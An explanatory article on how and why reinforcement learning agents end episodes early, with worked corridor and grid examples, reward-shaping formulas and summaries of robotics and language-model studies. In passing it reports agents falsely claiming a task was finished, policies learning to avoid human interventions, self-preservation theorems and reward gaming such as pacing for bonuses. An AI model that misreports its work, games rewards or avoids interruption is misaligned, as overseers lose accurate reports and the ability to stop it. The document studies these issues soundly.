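# Early termination and abort behaviour in reinforcement learning agents

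## What counts as ending an episode early?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a designer attaches to events in a task, such as scoring points in a game, walking a metre or passing a software test. Most training is divided into episodes, each of which is one run of the task from a starting state to an ending. An episode ends early if it stops before the task reaches the outcome its designer intended. Sometimes the agent ends the run because stopping scores better than continuing. For example, a walking robot that loses points for every jerky movement may learn to fall over immediately. In other cases a clock, a trainer or a safety monitor ends the run, and the agent has to learn from an incomplete attempt. Either way, the ending determines which rewards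 the agent can still collect, so changing how episodes end can change what the agent learns to do.

### A robot in a corridor

A robot starts in cell 3 of a six-cell corridor, with an open stairwell in cell 1 and a charging dock in cell 6. Its *state* is the cell it is in, and its *actions* are moving one cell left or right. It loses one point for each move and earns ten for reaching the dock. Falling into the stairwell carries no further penalty. The run ends when the robot reaches the stairwell or the dock. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state, such as "always go right".

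The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Going right yields −1, −1 and then 9 (10 for the dock, minus 1 for the move), a return of 7. Going left gives a return of −2. Designers often multiply each reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the route to the dock has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 9 = 5.39. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward under a given policy. Without discounting, "always go right" gives cell 3 a value of 7 and cell 5 a value of 9.

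If we add a jammed door between cells 4 and 5 that opens on one push in twenty on average, the robot needs an average of 22 moves to reach the dock, and the expected return of going right drops to 10 − 22 = −12. Taking the stairwell still returns −2, so a robot that has learned these values correctly drives down the stairs. This is *strategic quitting*, in which an agent has learned to end the episode early because ending scores higher than continuing.

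### Four ways for a run to end

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a widely used software interface between agents and tasks, distinguishes two kinds of ending. *Termination* happens when the agent reaches a state that ends the task, typically success or failure, and *truncation* happens when time runs out on an episode that could have continued. The documentation of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, defines truncation slightly more broadly, as an ending caused by any condition outside the formal task, such as a robot leaving its permitted area.

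The agent can also end the episode itself by taking a *stop action*, or a person or monitor outside the task can end it through an *interruption*.

| Ending | Walking robot | Video game | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | Its torso hits the floor | The player loses the last life or clears the last level | The tests pass and the environment closes the task |
| Truncation | The simulator's step limit runs out | The frame limit runs out mid-level | The token or turn limit runs out mid-edit |
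| Stop action | It sends a "finished" command and sits down | It picks "quit" from the menu | It calls "done" |
| Interruption | An engineer presses the emergency stop | An experimenter switches the console off | The user cancels the run, or a monitor blocks it |

The table sorts endings by who or what ends the run, not by why. If a robot deliberately falls to avoid further penalties, the log records an ordinary termination. An agent can therefore quit strategically without a stop action, as long as it can bring about some other ending.

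Getting an agent to use a stop action well can take a separate component. In *object navigation*, a robot searches a building for a named object and must declare "Done" when it has found it. The system in *Learning to Terminate in Object Navigation* (2023) adds to the ordinary policy a second model that predicts only whether to stop. At test time, the system issues "Done" outright when the two models' probabilities for stopping add up to at least 1.5, and it removes "Done" from the available actions when the second model's output is against stopping.

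Interruption fits the software less well. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) formally models an overseer who keeps a running tally of costs that the agent cannot see and becomes more likely to end the episode as the tally rises. But if an interface has flags only for termination and truncation, a developer must record an emergency stop as one or the other, and the choice affects learning. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) records it as truncation, because with the termination label the policy learned to avoid interventions above all else, even when the added reward was set to zero.

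Agents can differ widely in how their episodes end. In *Mind2Act World*, a robotics benchmark, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran three language-model agents through 900 simulated manipulation episodes each and logged why every episode ended. Google's Gemini-4-Argon chose to stop in 829 episodes and reached a limit on decisions or simulated time in only 6. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose to stop in 385 and reached a limit in 380. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose to stop in 460, reached a limit in 104, and received the environment's completion flag in the other 336. Gemini used about 33 of the 150 decisions allowed per episode and succeeded in only 42 episodes. It clearly ended episodes early, but the counts don't show whether it did so strategically.

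### Why an ended episode is worth zero

An agent receives no more rewards after a run ends, but theory often assumes that runs never stop. Towers and colleagues describe how the field reconciles the two by having the agent enter an imagined *absorbing state* at the end of the run. The agent never leaves this state, and every reward in it is zero, so its value is exactly zero. The corridor run to the dock then yields −1, −1, 9, 0, 0, 0 and so on for ever, and the sum is still 7.

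The agent can still receive a reward on the step into the terminal state, and the ten points for the dock come on that step. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) makes such a reward explicit in its model of hospital treatment. "The reward for ending" means only this last reward.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove that for a value-maximising agent, dying is equivalent to entering a zero-reward state. They point out that the reward assigned to that state determines the agent's estimate of the value of dying, and therefore how it behaves. A reward of zero is attractive to an agent that expects losses and unattractive to one that expects gains.

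Truncation cuts off rewards that would have kept coming, so many algorithms fill in an estimate of the last state's value. This is called *bootstrapping*, and *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends it for any ending that the environment did not cause. Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference between termination and truncation with a racing car that must complete a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as termination, the car may cross the line in a skid that would have wrecked it a moment later, because nothing after the finish affects its reward. If the finish counts as truncation, the car learns to drive as though the race continued, which is safer and somewhat slower.

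### The stopping rule

A simple rule follows from the zero. A value-maximising agent in state $s$ ends the episode when

$$r_{\text{end}}(s) > \mathbb{E}\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,].$$

The left side is the reward for ending now, with zero for everything afterwards. The right side is the expected return from continuing, which is the next reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$. That value already includes the option of stopping later, so the rule compares stopping now with the best plan that takes at least one more step. If the exit is some distance away, as the stairwell is, whatever return the agent loses in getting there counts against ending.

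Discounting alone can make it optimal to end an episode early. Suppose cell 3 of the original corridor, without the jammed door, has a button that ends the run and gives a reward of 6. Without discounting, continuing to the dock is worth 7, so the robot should ignore the button, but at γ = 0.9 continuing is worth only 5.39, so the robot should press it.

The rule assumes that the agent's estimates are correct, but an agent that is still learning may have wrong ones. A robot that has never reached the dock has never received the ten points. It has only received penalties for moving along the corridor, so it estimates that leaving by the stairwell gives the smallest total penalty. It may therefore quit there before learning that this estimate is wrong.

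### The same terms in language models

The vocabulary above applies almost directly to language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), defines the state as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action as the next token, and the transition as appending that token to the text. The episode ends when the model emits an end-of-text token, which is a stop action, or reaches a maximum length, which is a truncation. An agent that works over many turns often has two levels of stopping. The end-of-text token ends a single message, and a "done" call, or a message that requests no further tool, ends the whole task.

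Yang and colleagues stress that in classic tasks the environment typically decides when an episode ends, whereas a model's response has no length fixed in advance. The policy determines the length, so training can increase or decrease it like any other behaviour. Most training gives one reward at the end (for example, based on whether the answer is correct) and sets the discount factor γ to 1, so length does not affect the return. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer of 100 tokens would keep about 91% of its reward and one of 1,000 tokens about 37%, which would strongly favour short answers.

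Training then works on whole attempts. *Policy-gradient* methods sample attempts from the current policy, raise the probability of the actions in attempts that did better than some baseline, and lower it for those that did worse. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common choice for language models, takes its baseline from a group of attempts at the same prompt. As *Range-GRPO* (2026) explains, each attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the attempt receives that advantage. This includes the end-of-text token. Suppose one of four attempts at a hard problem is correct and receives a reward of 1, while the other three are wrong and receive 0. The correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73. If instead no attempt solves the problem, but one receives a reward of 0.3 for declining to answer, its advantage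 is also 1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference in scale. (A variant, Dr. GRPO, omits this division, so the two advantages are 0.75 and 0.225.) With either method, the policy is trained to repeat an attempt if its reward is above the group's mean, even if that reward is low. GRPO also doesn't estimate how much reward the policy would have received by continuing from the point where an attempt stopped. *Learning Without Critics* (2025) notes that GRPO has no learned value function and cannot assign credit within an episode. If the policy learns to follow the stopping rule, it does so through selection among finished attempts.

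### Telling strategic quitting from its look-alikes

A run can end short of its goal for reasons unrelated to the score. The agent may have reached the time or step limit, lack the skill to continue, or mistakenly treat the task as finished.

Cut-offs should be easy to identify if the log records why each episode ended. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats a response that reaches its token cap as *censored*, a term from survival statistics. The observer knows that finishing would have taken more tokens than the cap allowed, but not whether the answer would have been right, so the evidence doesn't justify marking the response wrong or calling it a surrender. If the log gives no reason, an experimenter can raise the limit and see whether the endings move, but this test can mislead when the agent knows the limit. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents searched a source that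 kept failing, under a budget stated in the prompt. Doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth, with no gain in success, even though the agents themselves chose when to stop.

Agents that work on long tasks often falsely believe they have finished. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test built on simulated patient-advocacy cases, 744 of 1,053 incomplete runs (71%) ended because the agent called "finish" with required work still open. Only 3% of these early finishes contained no work. Reviewers who did not know the grades found that 717 of the agents' closing summaries clearly claimed completion, and 233 of those (32%) came from runs that had missed required outcomes. A claim of completion is weak evidence of belief if the claim itself earns reward, so these 233 may not all be honest mistakes. A better test is to show the agent an accurate list of what remains undone.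 An agent that was mistaken should resume work, while one that quit strategically has no new reason to continue.

Lack of skill is harder to separate from quitting, since a clumsy robot and a quitting robot can produce the same fall. The most informative experiment here keeps the physics, observations and time limit fixed, changes only the reward for ending or continuing, and retrains the agent to see whether the quitting changes too. Martin and colleagues provide the theoretical basis for this test. An ideal agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards are non-negative and seeks it when they are negative, with no change in its abilities. In the corridor with the jammed door, the stopping rule also predicts where the switch should occur. Going right is worth the dock's reward minus 22 and the stairwell is worth −2, so the robot should stop quitting once the dock's reward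 passes 20. There is no reason to expect falls caused by a faulty wheel to stop at that value. The location of the switch matters because a larger reward may also help a clumsy robot learn, so a gradual decline in falls would fit either explanation.

The retraining is essential because a policy's behaviour comes from the rewards it was trained on. The policy doesn't use a reward function as it runs, so changing the reward at test time has no effect by itself. A language model's prompt can state a new reward or penalty, but this tests only whether the model responds to stated incentives. A model that learned to quit in training may keep quitting after the incentive to quit is gone.

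Some stops seem to be even simpler habits. *Compiled Agency* (2026) had coding agents develop programs that play games, from a small dungeon crawler to StarCraft II and Civilization, and let the agents decide when to stop. Sessions that had not yet plateaued tended to stop at a transcript length typical of the model, with little difference between games. The paper presents this as a predictive description and does not claim to have found the mechanism. If the agents were stopping strategically, the length should vary more with the game, since the remaining gains presumably differ.

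An agent's lack of skill can also give it a strategic reason to stop. A weak agent expects to earn little by continuing, so ending the episode can give it a higher return. *Forced continuation* helps with these cases. Researchers restore the state in which the agent stopped, make it continue, and compare its average return over many tries with the return from stopping. If continuing earns less, the agent was right to stop under the reward it was given, however poor its skills. If continuing earns more, stopping was a mistake, and the cause is more likely to be a bad estimate, a false belief or a habit than a reward that favours quitting.

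## When does ending early earn more than going on?

Suppose the robot's corridor is longer, with the charging dock 15 moves away and the open stairwell one move away. Each move still subtracts one point, reaching the dock earns ten and entering the stairwell earns nothing. Without discounting, going to the dock returns 10 − 15 = −5 and driving into the stairwell returns −1, so a robot that maximises its return chooses the stairwell. It does so even though no door is jammed this time and it knows the way to the dock, because the dock's ten points don't make up for the 15 lost on the way.

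To reverse the choice, the designer has to make the dock worth more than 14, because reaching it takes 14 more moves than reaching the stairwell. Alternatively, the designer can leave the dock at ten and cut the cost of a move below 10/14, or about 0.71. In general, if a goal is worth $G$, each step costs $k$, and the goal and a worthless exit are $n_g$ and $n_e$ steps away, going on earns more when

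$$G > k\,(n_g - n_e).$$

A designer who sees the robot leaving might instead add 1.5 to the reward for every move, so that each one earns 0.5. (Robotics designers often add a constant like this, called a *survival bonus*.) The stairwell now returns 0.5 and the dock returns 15 × 0.5 + 10 = 17.5, so docking earns more than quitting. But if episodes stop after 100 steps, the robot can earn 50 by pacing back and forth until the limit, without ever docking. A robot that can observe the time step can earn 59.5 by pacing until it has just enough moves left and docking on move 99.

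A smaller addition to the reward per move would have worked. If the robot can't time its arrival by the clock, it leaves when a move earns less than about −0.71, goes to the dock when a move earns between −0.71 and 0.12, and paces when a move earns more than 0.12. The designer started at −1 and added enough to raise the reward above 0.12.

### Why adding a constant can change the best policy

The corridor is one case of a general result. Take an episode of $T$ steps with rewards $r_0, \dots, r_{T-1}$ and add a constant $c$ to each of them. The new return is

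$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t (r_t + c) \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t \;+\; c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

Without discounting, the last term is $cT$. If every policy produces episodes of the same length, as in a game of exactly 100 moves, this term adds the same amount to each policy's return and their ranking stays the same. If the agent can influence $T$, a positive constant favours policies with long episodes and a negative one favours policies with short episodes. The constant needed to change the best policy depends on the other rewards, but without discounting, a large enough constant of the right sign will reverse the ranking of any two policies whose average episode lengths differ.

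Discounting weakens the effect, because the extra term cannot exceed $c/(1-\gamma)$. With γ = 0.9 and 0.5 points per move, going straight to the dock is worth 6.26 and pacing is worth 5.00, so the robot docks. With γ = 0.99, docking is worth 15.7 and pacing is worth 31.7, so it paces. Raising the discount factor for an unrelated reason may therefore stop the agent from finishing its task.

Adding a constant causes this problem because it changes the rewards during the episode but leaves the reward in the absorbing state at zero. The designer could offset this by also giving 1.5 for every unused step up to the limit of 100. Every policy would then gain 150 points, giving 149 for the stairwell, 145 for the dock and 50 for pacing. This would restore the original ranking, and the robot would go back to quitting. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't cause the problem, since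 it scales every return equally.

### The sign of the rewards

Martin and colleagues derive their results about death and the sign of the rewards from a simple model. An agent acts, and the environment returns a percept, which is an observation and a reward. The agent dies if no percept arrives. The probabilities of the possible percepts may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of death.

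They prove in Theorem 5 that death is equivalent to a state with zero reward. The proof assigns the missing probability to such a state. Because its reward is always zero, the state adds nothing to the expected return, so no policy's value changes.

Together, Theorems 7 and 8 cover positive and negative rewards for an agent that knows its environment. Both follow from certain death having a value of zero.

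- **Theorem 7 (self-preservation).** If bounded rewards are never negative and at least one available action has a value other than zero, that value must be positive and so beats death.
- **Theorem 8 (death-seeking).** If bounded rewards are always negative, every action that doesn't bring certain death has a negative value, so death beats it.

Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the range from 0 to 1 into −1 to 0. This makes death the best possible outcome instead of the worst, even though the task is otherwise unchanged.

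Theorem 7 rules out certain death, but the agent may still risk dying for a higher reward. With γ = 0.9, an agent that can safely earn 0.1 per step forever has a value of 1. If it can instead earn 1 on each step it survives, with a 30% chance of dying at each step, its value is 0.7/(1 − 0.63), or about 1.89, so it takes the risk. The theorems also don't cover tasks like the corridor, where moves lose points and reaching the dock earns them. In such tasks, whether ending early earns more depends on the sizes of the rewards and the distances.

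Martin and colleagues warn that the agents people actually build may behave differently from the ones in their proofs, which are idealisations that no computer could run. Learning is one likely source of difference. They also study AIXI, an ideal agent that has to infer what its environment is like. AIXI can't learn from its own death because it observes nothing afterwards, and each risky step it survives strengthens its belief that the environment is safe. Its estimate of the chance of dying on its current path approaches zero, even if the danger is real. A robot in training, however, can learn from falling, because its trainer restarts it after every fall and the fall goes into its training data.

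The paper tentatively proposes using death-seeking as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became competent enough, which might stop it from improving itself further. The paper concedes that such an agent would be dangerous in its own right, and that a safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design. The proposal also depends on the agent expecting losses from going on, and the corridor suggests that a few large positive rewards could reverse that expectation.

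### Thresholds in a small grid world

Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence has a well-known example with rewards of both signs. A robot moves on a grid of three rows and four columns with one blocked cell. One exit is worth +1 and the exit next to it is worth −1. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time, and a robot that hits a wall stays where it is. Every other cell carries a reward $R$, usually −0.04, and there is no discounting. Gao (2021), in *Lecture 18 Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, gives the best policy for several values of $R$:

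| Reward per cell, $R$ | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Generally head for the nearest exit, even if it is worth −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and risk slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Take the longer, safer route to +1, with a small risk left |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all, even if this means bumping into walls many times |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits for ever |

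Other policies are best in the gaps between these ranges. The textbook exercise is to find all the thresholds, and AIMA-exercises' *Exercise 17.7* includes the hint that the value of any fixed policy is linear in $R$. The slope is the average number of steps before the robot exits, as in the $cT$ term, and the intercept is the average reward at the exit.

In the cell one move from the −1 exit and two moves from the +1 exit, a robot that heads for +1 needs 2.33 steps on average and has a value of 2.33$R$ + 0.75. If it heads for −1, it needs 1.38 steps on average and has a value of 1.38$R$ − 0.82. The two values are equal at $R$ ≈ −1.65. When $R$ is lower than that, heading for −1 is better because the penalty for the extra step or so outweighs the gain from the better exit.

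Solving the equations for the whole grid gives the same thresholds of −0.0850 and −0.0221, but slightly different values for the other two, −0.4526 and −1.6497. The solution also corrects one arrow in Gao's diagram for the harshest range. That arrow points the robot in this cell towards +1 at every $R$ below −1.6284, but the −1 exit is the better choice there too once $R$ falls below −1.65.

The threshold for quitting also depends on where the robot is. In the corner that is one move from −1 and four from +1, the robot starts taking the −1 exit at $R$ ≈ −0.45. In the cell above, it doesn't take that exit until $R$ falls to −1.65. A robot could therefore finish the task from most starting cells but quit from a few, and an average over all starting cells would not show this.

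Published values for this grid can differ because authors apply the step penalty differently. Hahsler's *MDP* leaves it out on the final move, so the starting cell has a value of 0.745 instead of Gao's 0.705. The best policy is the same in both versions because each episode has exactly one final move, so every policy that reaches an exit gains the same 0.04. A constant reward favours one episode length over another only if the robot receives it on every step.

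### Tasks that never end

Some tasks, such as managing a warehouse's stock, have no episodes. In these *continuing tasks*, the usual measure of a policy is its long-run average reward per step. Adding $c$ to every reward raises every policy's average by $c$, so the ranking doesn't change. Discounted values all rise by $c/(1-\gamma)$, which is the earlier formula with an infinite $T$.

A constant offset in the values can still make learning harder. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Reward Centering* with a loop of three states in which one transition gives a reward of 3 and the other two give 0. With γ = 0.99, the states are worth 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Nearly all of each value is the same offset of 100, which is the average reward of 1 divided by 1 − γ. A learning algorithm must estimate this offset separately for each state, and small errors in those estimates can hide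 the differences that matter for choosing actions. *Reward centering* subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward, which leaves values of 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

To test the method, Naik and colleagues used a task in which an agent accepts or rejects jobs for a set of servers. They made five versions by adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. A standard algorithm called Q-learning learned at very different rates in the five versions, even though the same policy is best in all of them. With centering, the learning curves were nearly the same.

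The effect also appears in larger tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) added 100 to every reward in a set of simulated robot tasks. A humanoid robot trained with the SAC algorithm ended up performing slightly worse than random actions. With centering, it lost about 3% of its advantage over random actions.

Reward centering is unsafe in episodic tasks, as Naik and colleagues point out. In a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, the average reward is −1, so centering turns every reward into zero and makes all policies equally good, including those that never reach the goal. In the long corridor, centering would stop the robot from quitting. A robot that always takes the stairwell has an average reward of −1, and subtracting that makes the reward for each move zero, so docking returns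 10 and taking the stairwell returns 0. But the robot would then have no reason to hurry, because docking on move 99 would be as good as docking on move 15.

### Restarting at a price

A designer can let the task continue after a fall, so that the robot receives a penalty, returns to its starting position and keeps earning reward. Ending a run then brings the penalty and some lost time, but the robot keeps its future rewards. Wan and colleagues studied this arrangement with five simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d) and four learning algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO). The robots earned reward for moving forward quickly. Each combination of robot and algorithm was trained ten times, for three million steps each time.

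In the first set of experiments, the simulator deducted 10 points and reset the robot automatically whenever it fell or flipped over. The researchers compared policies trained in this continuing version with policies trained in an episodic version, where only rewards before the reset counted. They tested both for 10,000 steps in the continuing version. In most cases, the policies trained there earned more and fell more often. With SAC, the humanoid trained in the continuing version reset about 164 times and earned 8.01 points per step, while the one trained in the episodic version reset 1.4 times and earned 6.16. Faster, riskier movement earned more when the robot lost only 10 points for a fall and could start again, but episodic training taught it to stay upright because a fall ended all future rewards.

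The researchers then changed the price of a reset to 1 or 100 points. The number of resets was lower at the higher price in 15 of the 20 combinations of robot and algorithm. The humanoid gave the clearest results:

| Algorithm | Resets, price 1 | Resets, price 100 | Reward per step, price 1 | Reward per step, price 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 338 | 76 | 7.76 | 7.47 |
| TD3 | 275 | 5.5 | 6.21 | 7.78 |
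| SAC | 215 | 2.2 | 7.64 | 7.61 |
| PPO | 202 | 112 | 7.66 | 6.28 |

The reset counts are averages over 10,000 steps, and the rewards exclude the reset penalty. With SAC and the higher penalty, the humanoid almost stopped falling and lost practically no speed, so its earlier falls had gained it very little. With TD3, it also became faster. If TD3 had already found the best policy at the lower penalty, its reward couldn't have risen as much as it did, because it would have been losing only about 0.03 points per step to resets. The higher penalty must therefore have helped the algorithm learn. Wan and colleagues accordingly describe the reset penalty as something to tune, as well as a fact about the task. However, with DDPG and TD3, the Ant robot earned much less reward at the higher penalty and fell slightly more often.

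In these experiments, the robots could affect resets only by falling or staying up. A separate set of experiments turned off the automatic resets and gave each robot an extra action, a number between 0 and 1 that set the probability of a reset on that step. A fallen robot now had to detect that it couldn't get up and trigger a reset itself. In principle this control should help, because the robot can skip resets it doesn't need.

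In practice, many combinations of algorithm and environment earned about as much as they had with automatic resets, and PPO did better on HalfCheetah and Ant. But all four algorithms did considerably worse on the humanoid, which has by far the largest range of possible states. With DDPG, the humanoid reset itself about 3,120 times in 10,000 steps, against 331 times with automatic resets. Its reward fell from 6.12 to 4.10 points per step, which is less than the roughly 4.6 that random actions earned with automatic resets.

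The robot more likely restarted every three steps because DDPG failed to learn when a reset was worthwhile than because restarting was a good strategy. The same algorithm had already found a policy that earned much more with the same robot body. The number of resets also varied widely between runs, with a standard error of about 1,300, so the average may not describe a typical run.

### When the agent isn't good enough yet

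The long corridor assumed a robot that always reaches the dock once it sets out. Suppose instead that the dock is worth 20, the robot succeeds with probability $p$, and a failed attempt uses up all 15 moves and earns nothing. Going on now returns 20$p$ − 15 on average, and leaving still returns −1. Going on is better only if

$$20p - 15 > -1, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 0.7.$$

A robot that succeeds 90% of the time expects a return of 3 and should go to the dock. A robot that succeeds 40% of the time expects −7 and should take the stairwell. Both have the same rewards and the same corridor, and only their skill differs. Cheaper failures lower the bar: if failed attempts ended after five moves on average, the robot would need to succeed only 40% of the time. (A similar calculation gives the confidence below which a language model scores better by declining to answer a question.)

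This can keep an unskilled robot from improving. Suppose 50 attempts would steadily raise its success rate at reaching the dock from 40% to 90%. During those attempts it would earn about one point less per episode than by leaving, or about 50 points less in total. Afterwards it would earn four points more per episode, so it would recover the loss within 13 episodes. But the return counts only the rewards in the current episode, so later gains from practice don't affect the choice. The robot leaves after one move and learns nothing about the rest of the corridor.

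Learning algorithms usually include some random exploration to prevent this, but it may not be enough. If the robot moves left or right at random, with no step limit, it reaches the dock before the stairwell in only one episode out of 16. The successful episodes take 85 moves on average and so return 20 − 85 = −65, while the failed ones last about ten moves and return about −10. An algorithm that scores whole episodes by their return would therefore rank the robot's first successes below its failures. An algorithm that estimates a value for each cell can do better, because it can learn from the same 85 moves that the cell next to the dock is valuable, and then that the cell before it is too, without crediting or penalizing the robot's detours.

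Wan and colleagues found a related shortage of experience when they gave robots control over resets. Three of their algorithms start by collecting data with random actions. If the robot picks its reset probability at random, it resets on half of all steps, and its chance of getting through ten steps without a reset is about one in 1,000. Most of the data would then come from within a few steps of the starting position. The researchers therefore used much lower reset probabilities in this first phase. They also tried less random variation in the reset action for DDPG and TD3, and a lower target for randomness with SAC, because SAC's usual setting left the robots resetting very often even at the end of training. These resets came from random exploration rather than a learned preference for quitting, but they had the same effect on the data.

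Ending episodes too rarely can also leave a robot with too little useful experience. In another experiment, Wan and colleagues removed resets entirely from tasks in which the robot could always recover in principle. A humanoid meant to stand up was stuck in one low position for long stretches because its exploration was too weak to get it out. When the simulator returned robots to their starting positions at random, with a probability of at most 1% per step, the final policies were significantly better overall. These resets worked where the robots' own early resets had not, because they were rare enough to allow long runs and didn't depend on the robot's estimate of whether going on was worthwhile.

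## How do step costs, survival bonuses and other shaping rewards change the choice?

A designer whose robot keeps quitting can change the step cost, reward the robot for every step it survives, penalize it for failing, or replace costs with rewards between 0 and 1. The table shows each change applied to the long corridor, where the dock is 15 moves away and gives ten points, the stairwell is one move away, and a time limit ends any episode that reaches 100 steps. Rewards are not discounted.

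| Reward, besides the ten points for docking | Stairwell | Dock | Stay in the corridor until step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step cost of 1 | −1 | −5 | −100 |
| Step cost of 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | −50 |
| Step cost of 1, survival bonus of 1.5 | 0.5 | 17.5 | 50 |
| Step cost of 1, penalty of 5 for the stairwell | −6 | −5 | −100 |
| Between 0 and 1 per move, higher nearer the dock | 0 | 18.4 | 85.4 |

A step cost discourages an agent from taking longer than necessary, but it also encourages the agent to end the episode early. A survival bonus has the opposite effects. If both apply to every step, only the difference between them affects the agent's choice.

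The penalty makes the stairwell worse without making it worthwhile to stay in the corridor. But it must apply only to failure. If every ending carried a five-point penalty, docking would return −10 and the robot would choose the stairwell again.

In the last row, a move that leaves the robot $d$ moves from the dock earns $1 - d/16$. No reward is negative, so the robot has no reason to quit, but it collects the most reward by pacing beside the dock, because docking would stop further rewards.

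### A step cost when the goal is the only way out

A step cost is safe if an episode can end only in success, since the robot then has to finish the task to stop the penalties. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, set up tasks of this kind for simulated and real robots. In one, a simulated arm with two joints had to bring its fingertip to a target. It received −1 on every step until the fingertip was on the target and almost at rest. If the fingertip hadn't had to slow down, the arm could have learned to swipe through the target at speed.

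When the arm ran out of time, the episode continued. The researchers moved the arm to a new starting position, kept the same target and applied a penalty for the time the reset took. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the limit is 100 steps and each reset subtracts another 20. An arm that times out three times and then reaches the target in 25 steps has a return of 3 × (−120) − 25 = −385.

The same treatment would fix the long corridor. If a robot that falls down the stairwell restarts from the same cell in the same episode, falling once and then docking returns −6, while docking directly returns −5. The designer needs a reset penalty only if the restart could put the robot nearer the dock than it was before it fell.

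Vasan and colleagues compared the step cost with two other rewards, training 30 policies with each. One gave a point per step inside the target and subtracted the distance to it everywhere else. The other gave a point per step inside the target and nothing elsewhere. Policies learned fastest with the distance reward, but the step cost produced better final policies, which reached the target about three times as fast on an easy version of the task and twice as fast on a hard one. On the hard version, they also scored higher than the distance-trained policies on the distance reward itself.

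The main difficulty with a reward of −1 per step is that a robot that never reaches the target gets the same reward whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. Vasan and colleagues found that the number of times an untrained policy hit the target by chance was a good predictor of later success, and they treated ten hits in 20,000 steps as enough. The time limit affects the number of hits. A Franka robot arm that had to find a bean bag on a table averaged 13 hits with a limit of 150 steps and 7.8 with a limit of 750. A longer limit gives the robot more time to find the target, but it can also leave the robot stuck somewhere useless for longer. Because a time-out doesn't end the episode, the designer can adjust the limit without changing the task.

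Four real robots learned such tasks from camera images in 60,000 to 160,000 steps. On the two robot arms used to compare rewards, policies trained with a step cost were only marginally faster than those trained with a hand-designed reward, a smaller advantage than in simulation.

If the agent can also stop without succeeding, the size of the step cost matters, and the designer can let the success rate determine it. Russo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces*, trained agents to take noisy measurements, each with a step cost, then stop and give an answer. In one task, the agents had to find the place in a region with the highest concentration of copper. During training, the step cost falls if too few answers are right, so agents learn to stop later, and rises if more are right than necessary, so they learn to stop sooner. Agents that had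 also learned where to measure met their accuracy targets on four simulated tasks and on the copper task. The method needs training tasks with known answers, because it adjusts the step cost according to how many answers are right.

### Paying a robot to stay upright

Walking has no natural finish, so designers often give simulated walkers a survival bonus. In the Gym version of the humanoid task, the robot receives five points for every step on which it has not fallen, plus points for moving forward. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) points out that a humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000 points. Earlier papers had measured how quickly an algorithm reached 2,500 or 5,280 points, so a robot could pass the lower threshold by standing still. Mania and colleagues used a threshold of 6,000 instead.

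Their own algorithm often found policies that stood still. It makes small random changes to a policy's parameters, runs whole episodes with the changed policies, and moves the parameters towards the ones that scored better. Suppose walking adds one point per step to the bonus. A clumsy walker that falls after 100 steps earns 600 points, and it would have to stay up for more than 833 steps to beat a robot that stands still. Steady walking earns 6,000 points, but the algorithm can't reach it from standing still without passing through much worse policies. Standing still is then a *local optimum*, a policy that every small change makes worse even though a better one exists.

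Mania and colleagues subtracted the survival bonus during training and restored it for testing. Without it, standing earns nothing and the clumsy walker earns 100 points, so training favours early attempts at walking.

But removing the bonus can also stop a robot from learning to walk. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) used the TD3 algorithm to train a two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 points per step. They ran each version ten times and tested all the policies without a bonus. A bonus of 1, the simulator's default, gave by far the best results. With no bonus, the walker only learned to fall forwards, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced but never stepped forward. Early in training, the walker probably favours falling forwards because this earns some points for speed before the episode ends, while standing still earns none.

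The difference between the two papers may come from the algorithms. Mania and colleagues trained policies that always take the same action in the same state. They suggested that designers had included the bonus to help policies with random actions, which keep the agent moving anyway. TD3 fits that description better because it adds random variation to its actions during training. But the two papers also used different physics simulators, so we can't tell from their results whether the algorithms caused the difference.

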